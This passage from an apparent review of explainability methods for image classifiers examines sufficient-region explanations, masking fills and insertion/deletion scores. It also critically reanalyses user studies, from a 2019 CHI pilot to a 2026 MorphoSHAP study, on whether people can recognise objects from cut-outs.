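| One fill | one run of the network | 6 to 16 seconds for a photograph, with ReX |
| Set probability | many runs, giving an estimate | about a second or less for a small image, with Anchors |
| Every permitted fill | a proof, NP-hard in general | minutes to hours for a small image |

A proof that a region is sufficient covers only the permitted changes to the rest of the picture. Wu and colleagues set ε, the largest change allowed to a pixel, to 5 per cent of the brightness range for digits and 0.5 per cent for traffic signs. Changes this small make the rest of the picture slightly lighter or darker but don't hide it. For one handwritten zero, they found that no change of up to 1 per cent could alter the label, so at that setting even an empty region is sufficient. Showing a VeriX region on a black background would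 therefore suggest that the region is enough with everything else hidden, which the proof does not establish.

VeriX regions also tend to include empty background. For a handwritten "2", the explanation included black pixels that would have made the digit look like a "0" or a "3" if they had been white. The label depended partly on the absence of a stroke, which is hard to show in a cut-out whose hidden parts are also black.

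### How many sufficient regions does a photograph have?

In theory, an image can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient sets. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that labels a picture "green" if at least half of it is green. In an entirely green picture, any half of the regions is a minimal sufficient set. With 50 regions, there are about 126 trillion such sets, the most possible for any classifier.

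Most of these sets overlap heavily, so counting the ones that don't is more useful. Chockler and colleagues wrote MULTEX, a program that moves a circular window over the photograph, enlarges it until the network labels the visible part correctly, and then trims away unneeded pixels. They ran it with ResNet50 on about 3,900 ImageNet photographs. It found only one sufficient region in 8 per cent of them, two separate regions in 18 per cent and three or more in 74 per cent. The regions covered about 8 per cent of the image on average. When a region also had to reach 90 per cent of the original score, the share of photographs with only one rose from 8 to 52 per cent.

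Shitole, Li and colleagues also used the 90 per cent requirement in an earlier count, published in *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020). They divided each of the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set into 49 square patches and searched for small combinations that were enough for the VGG network. In 80 per cent of the photographs, 10 patches or fewer were enough. They report an average of 1.87 non-overlapping combinations per photograph, but their breakdown of the same search, in which 79 per cent of photographs have only one, implies an average closer to 1.2.

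Showing users several sufficient regions can reveal a fault that they would miss if they saw only one. ResNet50 labelled a picture of a tennis player "racket", and MULTEX found three separate sufficient regions. Two included part of the racket and scored about 0.23, while the third showed part of the player's shorts and scored 0.25. A user who saw only one of the racket regions would have had no reason to doubt the network.

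Network designs differ in how many sufficient regions they have and in what happens when part of one is missing. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, compared 13 networks on 5,000 photographs, using 49 patches, a blurred fill and the 90 per cent requirement. They allowed regions to overlap, so their counts are higher:

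| Network | Sufficient sets per photograph | Average size, in patches | Smaller subsets that keep at least half the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (older convolutional) | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50-D (newer convolutional) | 9.9 | 6.0 | 332 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional, with ideas from transformers) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
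| DeiT-S, trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

The last column shows the biggest difference. When Jiang and colleagues removed patches from a sufficient set, the score of the older convolutional networks usually collapsed, as it does in the toy classifier when A or B is missing from {A,B}. In Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T it tended to fall gradually. The main cause was the type of normalisation, the step that rescales the numbers passing through a network. This surprised the researchers, because it mattered more than the choice between convolution and attention. Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation reduced the number of smaller subsets that kept much of the score by about 80 per cent. Layer normalisation rescales many learned patterns together, while batch normalisation rescales each one separately, which may allow a few strong ones to dominate.

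For a network like Swin-T, the border of a minimal sufficient region is somewhat arbitrary, because a patch just inside it may have raised the region from 89 to 90 per cent of the score.

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) used ReX to measure sufficient regions for 15 networks on 1,000 photographs. They required only that the label stay the same. The average size ranged from 5 per cent of the image for the largest ConvNeXt and EVA networks to 25 per cent for one Inception network. Inception v3, the network in the 2019 pilot, needed 24 per cent. Regions were 2.6 percentage points larger when the label was wrong.

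The region sufficient for classifying the same photograph differed from one network to another. Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so identical regions score 1. Average scores between the best networks of each design ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. For a photograph of a seashell, two networks' regions had no pixels in common.

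In the 2022 study, ordinary transformers mostly needed larger regions than convolutional networks, but in the 2025 study they mostly needed smaller ones. The 2025 study included much larger networks, accepted a lower score as enough, and replaced hidden pixels with a constant instead of a blur. Any of these differences could explain the reversal, so neither study supports a general claim about how much of a picture transformers need.

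### The fill problem

A photograph with 95 per cent of its pixels blanked out is unlike the images a network is normally trained on. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to virtually every masked image ReX produces, which makes the size of a sufficient region ambiguous. Inception v3 may need 24 per cent of the picture because it combines evidence from a wide area, or because large blank areas disrupt it. Kelly and colleagues suggest that networks that need large regions perform less well on such unfamiliar images, and that very small regions may be a sign of overfitting, meaning that the network has fitted its training examples too closely.

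Chockler and colleagues partly defend masking by arguing that a picture with something in front of the subject is still a valid picture, and that covering a cat's ear does not alter its eye. This is a good reason to treat pixels as independent of one another when hiding them. It is a weaker reason to expect the network to behave normally, since few photographs show a cat's eye with everything around it blank.

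The fill can also add evidence of its own. Shitole and colleagues used blur because a plain fill creates artificial edges that can distort the result. They also rounded the corners of their patches because a convolutional network might respond to sharp ones.

The shape of the mask can reveal the class. If someone blacks out exactly the pixels of a teapot, the picture still contains the teapot's silhouette. If the network then still outputs "teapot" because of the silhouette, the hidden pixels will wrongly seem unnecessary. Sufficiency tests have the same weakness. If a mask shows only the pot's plain glaze but traces its outline, the network may keep the label because of the outline. Coarse square patches reduce this risk, but they can't follow the border of a small region.

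Every way of filling in the rest of the image has a drawback. Plain colours look unnatural, and blur hides too little. Pasting in another photograph may add an object with its own label. The small changes that verifiers usually permit keep the picture realistic but hide almost nothing. A claim that a region is sufficient should therefore name the fill, and it is more convincing if it holds for several fills.

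### Insertion and deletion scores

Researchers often want to grade a whole heatmap instead of testing one region. The insertion score starts with a blurred picture and restores the original pixels in order of importance, recording the network's score for the label at each step. A good heatmap makes the score rise early. If φₜ is the picture after t of T steps and f is the network's score for the label, the insertion score is the area under the resulting curve:

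insertion = (1/T) Σ ½ [f(φₜ) + f(φₜ₊₁)], summed from t = 0 to T − 1

The deletion score is the same area when the program starts with the full photograph and removes the most important pixels first. Here a low number is good, because the score should fall early. For the toy classifier, three possible rankings give these results:

| Ranking, most important first | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
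|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| A, C, B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, B, C | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Insertion favours the ranking that begins with the smallest sufficient set. Deletion favours any ranking that begins with a minimal necessary set, so it does not distinguish C, A, B from A, C, B. A heatmap can therefore score well on one measure and only moderately on the other without being wrong.

Both scores test a heatmap against the network rather than against a box drawn around the object. But they average over every threshold, while a user sees a cut-out made with only one. They also have the fill problem at every step. And they don't show how many sufficient regions there are, since the ranking C, A, B gets the best possible insertion score without showing that A and B together are enough.

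Jiang and colleagues also used insertion to test whether evidence that works for one network works for another. They made heatmaps from one network, restored pixels in order of their heatmap values and recorded a second network's scores. Because some networks are more confident than others, they rescaled each result as (s − b)/(t − b), where s is the insertion score, t the network's average confidence on intact photographs and b its average on fully blurred ones. Heatmaps from older convolutional networks scored well on every type of network, but those from ConvNeXt scored markedly lower on the older networks. The older networks seem to rely on a narrower set of features, most of which the newer ones can also use.

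## Can people name the object from the decisive regions alone?

A region that is enough for a network to label an image may mean nothing to a person. Schuessler and Weiß tested whether twenty researchers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin could recognise objects from cut-outs, and presented the results in a short paper at CHI 2019, a conference on human-computer interaction. Participants usually recognised the object when the cut-out explained a correct label, but seldom did when it explained a wrong one. Schuessler and Weiß concluded that a very small cut-out can still retain "the essence of a decision", though their data support a more modest claim about recognising objects.

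### The experiment

Schuessler and Weiß photographed seven everyday objects and made two cut-outs of each. For one, Inception v3 labelled the photograph and LIME selected the regions that supported the label. For the other, four volunteers from the institute labelled the photograph and circled the regions they considered most relevant to their decision. When in doubt, they were to choose regions whose removal would make the object much harder to identify. The experimenters then printed the selections, cut them out by hand and smoothed the edges.

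One of the objects was a digital watch, which the network and a volunteer both labelled "clock". The volunteer circled the large digits, so a participant shown this region saw "11:48" on a grey oval. LIME's region had a jagged outline, included the digits for the seconds and extended down towards the small digits of the date.

In the first stage, each participant saw one cut-out for each of seven objects, chosen at random from the human and LIME versions. Participants named the object, rated how difficult this was from 1 to 5, and guessed whether a person or an algorithm had made the cut-out. In the second stage, they saw each original photograph beside both of its cut-outs, with a mark on any cut-out that explained a wrong label. They guessed again who had made each one. They also rated how far they would trust the classifier to label such objects correctly in future, assuming that an algorithm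 had made the cut-out. Fifteen of the twenty participants handed in the questionnaire, which was optional.

| | Correct label | Wrong label | Human cut-out | LIME cut-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition rate | 75.64% | 18.52% | 59.25% | 62.75% |
| Difficulty (5 is hardest) | 2.66 | 4.70 | 3.18 | 3.24 |
| Trust (5 is highest) | 3.89 | 2.17 | 3.83 | 2.99 |

The differences between correct and wrong labels were statistically significant on all three measures. The difference between human and LIME cut-outs was significant only for trust.

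People recognised objects at similar rates from the human and LIME cut-outs, but the experiment was too small to show that the two were equally good. Even if every trial counted as independent evidence, the true difference could be anywhere from about 15 percentage points in favour of the human cut-outs to 22 in favour of LIME's. The volunteers were also at a slight disadvantage, because their instructions for cases of doubt described necessary regions, ones whose loss would hurt recognition, while the experiment tested whether the regions were sufficient.

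In the first stage, participants correctly guessed whether a person or the algorithm had made a cut-out 57.45 per cent of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. When they saw both versions and the photograph, they were right 82.52 per cent of the time. Some participants said that people had concentrated on the object's overall shape and on regions that occur together, while the algorithm had picked out distinctive patterns in smaller areas. Schuessler and Weiß conclude that explanations are unique to the explainer. However, participants saw only one human cut-out per object, so they could not compare the work of two volunteers. The marks on wrong labels may also have helped, since participants could reasonably suspect that the algorithm had made the mistakes.

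### An error in the abstract

The reported average trust ratings were 3.83 for human cut-outs and 2.99 for LIME cut-outs, a difference of 28 per cent. The abstract gives the difference between human and algorithmic cut-outs as 79 per cent, but that figure matches the comparison between correct labels (3.89) and wrong labels (2.17). The paper's discussion has the same mix-up, giving 3.89 and 2.17 as the ratings for human and algorithmic cut-outs.

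Even the 28 per cent depends on the arbitrary choice to number the five answers from 1 to 5. If the experimenters had numbered them from 0 to 4, the difference would have been 42 per cent. Schüßler, the pilot's first author, notes in a later doctoral dissertation, *User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision*, that most methodologists treat home-made rating questions as ordinal, meaning that the order of the answers is informative but the distances between them may not be. It is safer to say that human cut-outs were rated 0.84 points higher on a five-point scale. Such ratings also may not measure trust in any useful sense.

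### How many trials, and how many pictures?

Schuessler and Weiß report percentages without the underlying counts, but readers can work them out. Fifteen participants with seven cut-outs each make 105 trials. The only split of those trials that produces both recognition rates is 59 successes out of 78 for correct labels and 5 out of 27 for wrong ones. The other two rates fit 32 out of 51 for LIME cut-outs and 32 out of 54 for human ones. Both splits total 64 successes, which is good evidence that the reconstruction is right.

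The paper doesn't report how many of the 14 cut-outs explained a wrong label. Each cut-out had seven or eight viewers on average in the first stage, so 27 trials suggest three or four. The trust ratings suggest four. Everyone saw all 14 cut-outs in the second stage, so the overall average rating should be halfway between the human and LIME averages, at 3.41. Four wrong labels would give 3.40, three would give 3.52, and five would give 3.28.

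The network can't have made all of these mistakes, because then only 24 of the 51 LIME trials would have involved a correct label, too few for the participants' 27 successes. At least one wrong label must have come from a volunteer, perhaps the one who saw a key in a photograph of a bottle opener.

So the pilot's main comparison probably depends on four wrong-label cut-outs. All five successes could have come from one of them, with nobody recognising the other three. The 19 failures with correct labels could have come from two or three very hard cut-outs or from occasional failures on all of them. The paper does not report results for each object, so readers cannot tell which happened.

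The significance tests don't take this into account. For recognition, Schuessler and Weiß report F(1,105) = 40.14, p < 0.001. The F value compares the difference between conditions with the variation that chance would produce. The 105 is the error degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information for estimating that variation. With fifteen people each contributing to both conditions, it should be about 14. The trust analysis has 205, close to the 210 ratings that fifteen people would give to 14 cut-outs. The paper describes the tests as repeated-measures analyses, which should account for several answers from one person, but these numbers suggest that the calculation treated every answer as independent.

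Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, explains why this matters using an experiment that tests ten rats on three days each. Analysing the 30 results as if they came from 30 rats gives 28 degrees of freedom instead of 8 and lowers the p-value from the correct 0.069 to 0.045, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. In another of Lazic's examples, a modest correlation between results from the same source raises the rate of false positives from 5 to 37 per cent. In the pilot, someone good at visual puzzles would tend to do well on all seven cut-outs, so seven answers from one person provide less evidence than one answer each from seven people.

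A gap of 57 percentage points would probably remain in a correct analysis by participant, but it is less clear that it would hold for other pictures. *Methodological issues when using face prototypes* illustrates the problem with 200 people who each measure the height of the same man and the same woman. Their measurements would establish these two heights very precisely but would tell us almost nothing about whether men are taller than women. Similarly, a thousand more participants would have improved the pilot's estimate for its four wrong-label cut-outs without making those four more representative of wrong-label cut-outs in general.

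### The essence of the object or of the decision?

Schuessler and Weiß reason that if a cut-out reduces an image to its essential parts, people should be able to identify the object from it, provided that the label is correct. Participants mostly could, so the cut-outs seem to have kept the parts a person needs to recognise the object. These are not necessarily the parts that determined the network's decision. Because a correct label is also the name of the object, the experiment can't distinguish a cut-out that conveys the decision from one that merely shows a recognisable piece of the object.

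Suppose the network labels a mug "bucket", and people who see only the cut-out also write "bucket". Their answers would be strong evidence that the cut-out conveys what led to the label. But the pilot's recognition rate counts only the true object as correct, so "bucket" would be a failure, just like a blank answer. We would therefore expect a rate of 18.52 per cent whether the cut-outs conveyed the wrong decisions very well or conveyed nothing. Schuessler and Weiß do not report how often participants named the network's wrong label, which could have distinguished these two cases.

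Participants rated wrong-label cut-outs 4.70 out of 5 for difficulty on average, with a standard deviation of 0.53, so nearly everyone found them very hard. People who thought they could see a bucket would probably have called the task easy, so it seems more likely that most participants had little idea what they were looking at. If so, the cut-outs were least informative for the classifier's mistakes, which are the decisions a user would most want explained.

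Such cut-outs could still be faithful, like the patches of snow that explained why a classifier labelled a husky "wolf". But Schuessler and Weiß do not report running the finished cut-outs through Inception v3, so we don't know whether it would have given them the same labels.

### Were the mislabelled objects simply harder to recognise?

The pilot compared cut-outs of different photographs, and the photographs that the network mislabels may also be harder for people to recognise. An odd angle or poor lighting could cause the network to mislabel a photograph and also make any fragment of it hard to recognise. The wrong label would then not be the cause of the low recognition rate.

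There is good evidence for such a link with household objects. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, showed people 4,771 photographs for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds and asked them to choose the object from 50 names. They measured a photograph's difficulty by the shortest viewing time at which at least half the people chose correctly. The accuracy of neural networks fell steeply on photographs that people needed longer to recognise. These photographs tended to show atypical or partly hidden objects, or to have difficult lighting.

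Other studies have found a weaker relationship. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), people's accuracy was only mildly correlated with the confidence of thirteen networks. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared the uncertainty of eight networks with how much people disagreed about the same images, and found correlations between 0.24 and 0.55. Many pictures that are hard for a network are therefore easy for people, so the network's errors alone are weak evidence that the photographs it mislabelled in the pilot were hard for people.

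But if the reconstructed counts are right, at least one wrong label came from a volunteer who had seen the whole photograph, not from the network. That is direct evidence that someone found the photograph confusing. With only about four wrong-label cut-outs, one or two confusing photographs could account for much of the gap. Comparing a correct-label and a wrong-label cut-out of the same photograph would have avoided this problem.

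### Would other regions have worked as well?

The claim that LIME and the volunteers selected the essential parts also needs a comparison with parts that nobody selected, because people are good at recognising objects from fragments. In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) showed people randomly chosen parts of 325 objects for at most 150 milliseconds and asked whether each was an animal, a chair, a face, a fruit or a vehicle. People were right 80 per cent of the time when about 35 per cent of the object was visible, and 59 per cent of the time when about 10 per cent was visible. Guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time.

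Choosing among five categories is easier than naming an object without any options, so these rates aren't a benchmark for the pilot's 75.64 per cent. They do show that people can recognise an object from a fragment that wasn't carefully chosen. Schuessler and Weiß did not test cut-outs with randomly chosen regions or report how much of each photograph was visible. We therefore can't tell how much of the participants' success was due to the selection of regions and how much to their ability to fill in what was missing.

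The pilot also did not measure how often participants could name the objects in the complete photographs, because they saw these only after the naming task. If some objects were hard to identify even in the complete photographs, showing only the cut-outs may account for less than the full 24 per cent failure rate.

### What survives

The pilot shows that people can often name an everyday object from a few of its regions. They did so in 59 of the 78 trials with a correct label, and no control condition is needed to show that this is possible. People named objects from both the volunteers' selections and LIME's. At most five of the 32 successes with LIME cut-outs could have involved a wrong label, so at least 27 came from regions that supported a correct label. LIME chose these regions by their effect on the network's score, without any information about what people find recognisable.

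The exact recognition rate is much less certain. It would have been about 57 per cent if the five people who did not return their questionnaires had failed on every correct-label cut-out, and about 82 per cent if they had recognised all of them. The participants were also a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to reach, and other groups might do better or worse. Schuessler and Weiß acknowledge this and planned to repeat the study with a more careful design.

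Schüßler, the first author, later took a less favorable view of the method. The dissertation's main text omits the pilot because of its "exploratory character", but Schüßler concluded from it that marking pixels is a "very limiting" way to explain why a classifier chose a label. By then both experimenters had worked on a larger study with a different task. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people to identify the attributes a network relied on, and checked their answers against a network whose biases the experimenters knew.

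## Which regions let people recognise the object most easily?

One cut-out can be far easier to recognise than another of nearly the same size from the same photograph. People seem to do best with connected regions that include a few distinctive details, and seeing part of the surroundings sometimes helps too. The 2019 pilot covered only seven objects, too few to show which properties of a cut-out matter. In larger experiments, researchers have cropped photographs step by step, uncovered them one superpixel at a time, or compared heatmap methods on cut-outs of equal area.

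### The smallest recognisable pieces

In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision* (2016), Ullman, Assif and colleagues looked for the smallest pieces of an image that people can still recognise. They took patches from ten greyscale images, each of an object from a different class, and showed them to people online. If at least half of the viewers recognised the object in a patch, the experimenters made five reduced versions by cropping the patch or lowering its resolution, and tested these on other people. They called a patch a "minimal recognisable configuration", or minimal image, if it reached the 50 per cent mark and none of its reduced versions did.

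About 14,000 people saw a total of 3,553 different patches. Each person saw only one patch from each image, because anyone who had seen a larger one might have remembered the answer. Participants had no time limit, and the experimenters enlarged every patch to the same size so that small patches would not be harder to recognise just because of their size.

Ullman and colleagues report that recognition fell steeply when a minimal image was reduced slightly further. The most damaging of the five reductions lowered the recognition rate by 57 percentage points on average. If 85 per cent of people recognised a minimal image, for instance, only 28 per cent would recognise that reduced version. The definition of a minimal image doesn't require such a large drop, because a fall from 51 to 49 per cent would satisfy it. But the 57-point figure describes the worst of five small changes, not a typical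 one.

Ullman and colleagues explain the drop in recognition by the lack of redundancy in a minimal image, where every remaining feature is essential. A complete photograph can lose one feature with little effect because many others indicate the same object. Recognition also dropped at the same patches for different viewers, which suggests that people rely on similar features whatever they have seen before.

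A small cut-out may therefore become unrecognisable after a slight change, such as showing the best two regions instead of the best three, or trimming a rough edge with scissors, as the experimenters did in the 2019 pilot. However, a minimal image shows a single window of the original image, while a cut-out can combine separate regions, such as a spout on one side and a handle on the other. We therefore can't infer from minimal images which separate regions would make the smallest recognisable cut-out.

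In *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026) repeatedly cropped 36 short kitchen videos, filmed from the cook's point of view, and asked more than 3,000 people what the cook was doing. As with still pictures, recognition fell sharply once a crop removed too much. People relied heavily on a few crucial details, such as a hand touching an object. These details can take up very little of the picture, so the visible area alone is a poor guide to what people will recognise.

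### Do people choose the best regions for other people?

In *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019) tested whether people are better than a network at choosing regions that let other people recognise an object. They recruited 377 online workers and used 300 ImageNet photographs, six from each of 50 classes. They used only photographs that all three networks in the experiment had labelled correctly, and divided each into 50 superpixels.

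In the first task, 68 workers saw whole photographs with their labels and clicked on the superpixels that helped them identify the object, starting with the most important. Five workers did this for each photograph, and Zhang and colleagues merged their lists into a single order. They made three more orders by ranking the superpixels by their estimated Shapley values for three networks: VGG19, Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet-V2. (They call the last one "ResNet", but it is not the ResNet50 of other studies.)

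In the second task, 309 other workers tried to recognise the objects. They started with one superpixel and could type up to three guesses before uncovering the next. They had no list of options, but synonyms and small spelling mistakes counted as correct. After 25 superpixels, the program revealed the whole photograph for a final round of guesses. Five workers saw each photograph in each of the four orders, for a total of 6,000 recognition tasks. In each group of five, the worker who needed the fewest superpixels earned a small bonus.

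| Source of the order | Images recognised within 5 superpixels | Images recognised over the whole task | Average superpixels needed (easy images) | Average superpixels needed (difficult images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 62 | 222 | 8.7 | 14.3 |
| People | 33 | 217 | 9.6 | 14.6 |
| Inception v3 | 21 | 236 | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| VGG19 | 16 | 244 | 13.1 | 15.8 |

Workers recognised the object early nearly twice as often with the order from Inception-ResNet-V2 as with the human order, but five superpixels, about a tenth of the picture, were enough for only 62 of the 300 images. Workers needed fewer superpixels with the network's order on 130 images, but fewer with the human order on 98.

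Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to context. They found that on the images where Inception-ResNet-V2 did much better, people had concentrated on the object, while the networks' orders also revealed informative surroundings. In a photograph of women in kimonos, people chose parts of the garment, but two of the networks' orders also revealed faces and hands early. A patch of patterned cloth is much easier to identify as clothing when there is a face above it.

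This explanation probably fits some photographs, but it doesn't fit the overall ranking well. VGG19 had the strongest tendency to put context first, and its order led to the fewest early recognitions. People had selected only about 43 per cent of its top five superpixels, compared with more than 80 per cent for the other two networks. Those two agreed with people about equally often, but one network's order led to 62 early recognitions and the other's to 21. Context can also be unhelpful, as in a photograph of a boathouse where the human order worked better than the networks' orders, which tended to start with sky, river and grass that fit many labels.

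Zhang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the human order came last over the whole task. VGG19 may have memorised more patterns, so that its ranking eventually included enough useful superpixels for most images. The length of the rankings may also have mattered. Their method ranked nearly all 50 superpixels for VGG19 and fewer for the other networks, while people selected only about 18 on average. Once a ranking ran out, the program uncovered the remaining superpixels at random, so the late part of the human order was often random.

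The instructions may also have affected the result. The first group of workers had to pick what helped them identify an object whose name they already knew, not what would help a stranger guess it. Zhang and colleagues did this deliberately, because the networks had not been trained to help people guess either, and they say that testing a different wording would require further experiments. The result therefore suggests that the regions people consider important are not always the ones that make an object easiest to recognise, but it is weak evidence that people are bad at choosing regions for others.

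Workers were also slower with the human order. On easy images they took 120 seconds on average, compared with 82 to 91 seconds with the networks' orders, even though the human order needed fewer superpixels than two of them. Zhang and colleagues again attribute the difference to early context. But each worker saw only one kind of order, so some of the difference could come from the human-order group being slower in general.

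### Connected or scattered?

Some heatmap methods score single pixels instead of superpixels, so their highest-scoring pixels can be scattered. *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2021) compared four methods using a version of Peekaboom, an online game in which one player uncovers parts of a picture and the other guesses what it shows. A heatmap replaced the first player. Workers first saw the top-scoring 5 per cent of the pixels and chose from several labels. If they chose wrongly or clicked "I don't know", the program uncovered more.

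About 3,200 workers judged 300 photographs of food and 950 of animals, with heatmaps computed for the network ResNet50. The score for each method is an area under a curve, like the insertion score, but with people's accuracy in place of the network's score:

| Method | Food | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.752 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.696 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.592 |
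| Plain gradients | 0.396 | 0.608 |
| Random pixels | 0.334 | 0.354 |

If workers count as correct from their first correct answer onwards, one minus the score is roughly the average share of the picture they needed to recognise the object. For animals, that share is 25 per cent with Grad-CAM and 65 per cent with random pixels.

Lu and colleagues think Grad-CAM probably did best because its regions are connected. For ResNet50 its heatmap has only 7 × 7 cells, so the top-scoring pixels form a few solid blobs. The other three methods work pixel by pixel, and guided backpropagation tends to pick out edges. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the methods may also have highlighted different parts of the photographs. Isolating the effect of connectedness would require comparing solid and scattered selections of equal area from the same part of the same picture.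 Testing randomly placed blobs as well as random pixels would also have helped.

Lu and colleagues found the result surprising at first, because heatmaps from guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad trace an object's outline more accurately than Grad-CAM's do. People can often see the object in such a heatmap. But a cut-out shows the photograph's own pixels, so a convincing heatmap can make a poor cut-out if it selects only thin lines along edges, which lack the colour and texture that a blob contains.

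A heatmap can also work well for people even when it does badly on a test of the network. On the food photographs, removing the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest reduced ResNet50's accuracy less than removing random pixels did, yet people did best with Grad-CAM. Of the four automated tests that Lu and colleagues tried, the one whose results best matched people's kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest, as a cut-out does.

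People can sometimes recognise an object despite gaps between its visible parts. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) reduced pictures of everyday objects without backgrounds to their contours and broke the contours into fragments. Fifty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 12 categories. Half of them saw the fragments as short line segments that followed the contour, and the other half saw dots. People did considerably better with the segments, whose direction indicates where the contour continues.

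People who saw 35 per cent of the fragments were right about half the time, compared with 8 per cent for guessing. According to the curve Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to their results, each doubling of the number of fragments added about 20 percentage points to people's accuracy. With complete contours, people were almost always right, although they saw no colour, texture or surroundings.

People can thus recognise an object from separate pieces if they can work out how the pieces join up. Randomly scattered pixels provide few clues about this. A cut-out made of three patches from different parts of an object falls somewhere in between, and how easily people recognise the object may depend on whether the visible edges line up across the gaps.

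### Cut-outs of equal area

The user study by Prabhakaran and colleagues, from September 2026, compared heatmap methods while showing the same amount of the picture. Their own method, MorphoSHAP, finds and scores nested shapes in three steps:

1. The program goes through the brightness levels of the image and finds every connected patch that is darker or brighter than its surroundings, then fills any holes in it. Two of the resulting shapes are either separate or one inside the other, like the hand of a clock inside the clock face. The program discards shapes that largely overlap with ones it has already kept.
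2. It assigns each shape one of eight sizes and one of six descriptions: elongated, circle, triangle, rectangle, polygon or complex.
3. It estimates a Shapley value for each shape with KernelSHAP, using about a thousand combinations of greyed-out shapes.

MorphoSHAP's output can be a heatmap, in which each pixel gets the sum of the values of all the shapes that contain it, or a sentence such as "mainly supported by a large elongated structure and a small circle". A pixel stays visible as long as any shape containing it is visible, so greying out the clock's hand has no effect while the whole face is visible. Pixels that belong to no shape are never hidden, so MorphoSHAP would not detect it if the network relied on them.

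In the study, each participant was supposed to judge 20 ImageNet photographs, five for each of four methods: MorphoSHAP, Grad-CAM, PartitionSHAP, which divides the image into rectangles, and ShapBPT, which builds regions by merging neighbouring pixels of similar colour (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026, *ShapBPT*). Each MorphoSHAP cut-out showed the single most important shape in the photograph. The other methods' cut-outs showed their top-scoring pixels, up to exactly the same area. For each photograph, participants saw one cut-out with its heatmap beside it and chose one of four labels or "Not sure".

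They then saw the original photograph, its correct label and all four heatmaps, and picked the one or two heatmaps that gave the clearest and most accurate explanation.

| Method | Recognition rate | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | not reported |

Recognition was high with all four methods, partly because participants had only four labels to choose from, and it was highest with Grad-CAM. The differences between methods were statistically significant overall, but that test shows only that the four rates are not all equal. It doesn't support Prabhakaran and colleagues' conclusion that MorphoSHAP significantly improves people's ability to identify the class. Even if every trial counted as independent evidence, the true difference between MorphoSHAP and Grad-CAM could be anywhere from about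 3 percentage points in favour of MorphoSHAP to 7 in favour of Grad-CAM. The 10-point gap between Grad-CAM and PartitionSHAP is harder to attribute to chance.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also found no significant difference between the methods in how long people took to decide. They still take MorphoSHAP's median time of 6.78 seconds, the shortest of any method, as a sign that it demanded the least mental effort.

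The reported numbers of participants and trials don't agree either. The paper gives 43 participants in some places and 42 in another, and 43 people judging 20 images each would make 860 trials, not the reported 976. With 976 trials, the reported recognition rates would produce a test statistic of about 4.4, which matches the published value, while 860 trials would produce about 3.9. So the analysis probably did use 976 trials, and either the reported number of participants is wrong or some people judged more images than planned. The match also suggests that the calculation treated each person's answers as independent of one another, as the calculation in the 2019 pilot seems to have done.

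### Why did people prefer a different method?

Grad-CAM had the highest recognition rate and the lowest reported preference. The two tasks differed in more than the question, so these results don't establish that people misjudge what helps them. In the recognition task, the equal-area rule trimmed Grad-CAM's broad blobs to the size of MorphoSHAP's shape. In the preference task, participants saw the full heatmaps and had instructions to avoid highlighted regions so broad that they became uninformative, which put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage.

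Participants could also see the whole photograph and its label when they stated their preference, which made it hard for them to judge how recognisable a fragment would be to someone else. The workers who chose superpixels for Zhang and colleagues had the same problem. It is easier to judge whether a heatmap neatly follows the object's outline, and MorphoSHAP's shapes follow visible edges by design.

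It isn't clear what the preference percentages measure. The three published figures add up to 99.9 per cent, which leaves almost nothing for PartitionSHAP, even though participants could choose two heatmaps each time.

Preferences also depend on the alternatives and the question. ShapBPT got 24.6 per cent here, but participants preferred it in an earlier 20-person study by its developers, Rashid and colleagues. *AIM* (2025), which introduced a way of making networks focus on the main object, reports 2,675 judgements from 107 people. They compared Grad-CAM heatmaps from an ordinary network and the modified one, and said which focused better on the object and less on irrelevant parts. They strongly preferred the modified network's heatmaps.

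In all three studies, participants preferred the researchers' own method. This doesn't make the results wrong, but the preferences don't show that people could recognise more or that the heatmaps were faithful.

### Area, connectedness, context and familiarity

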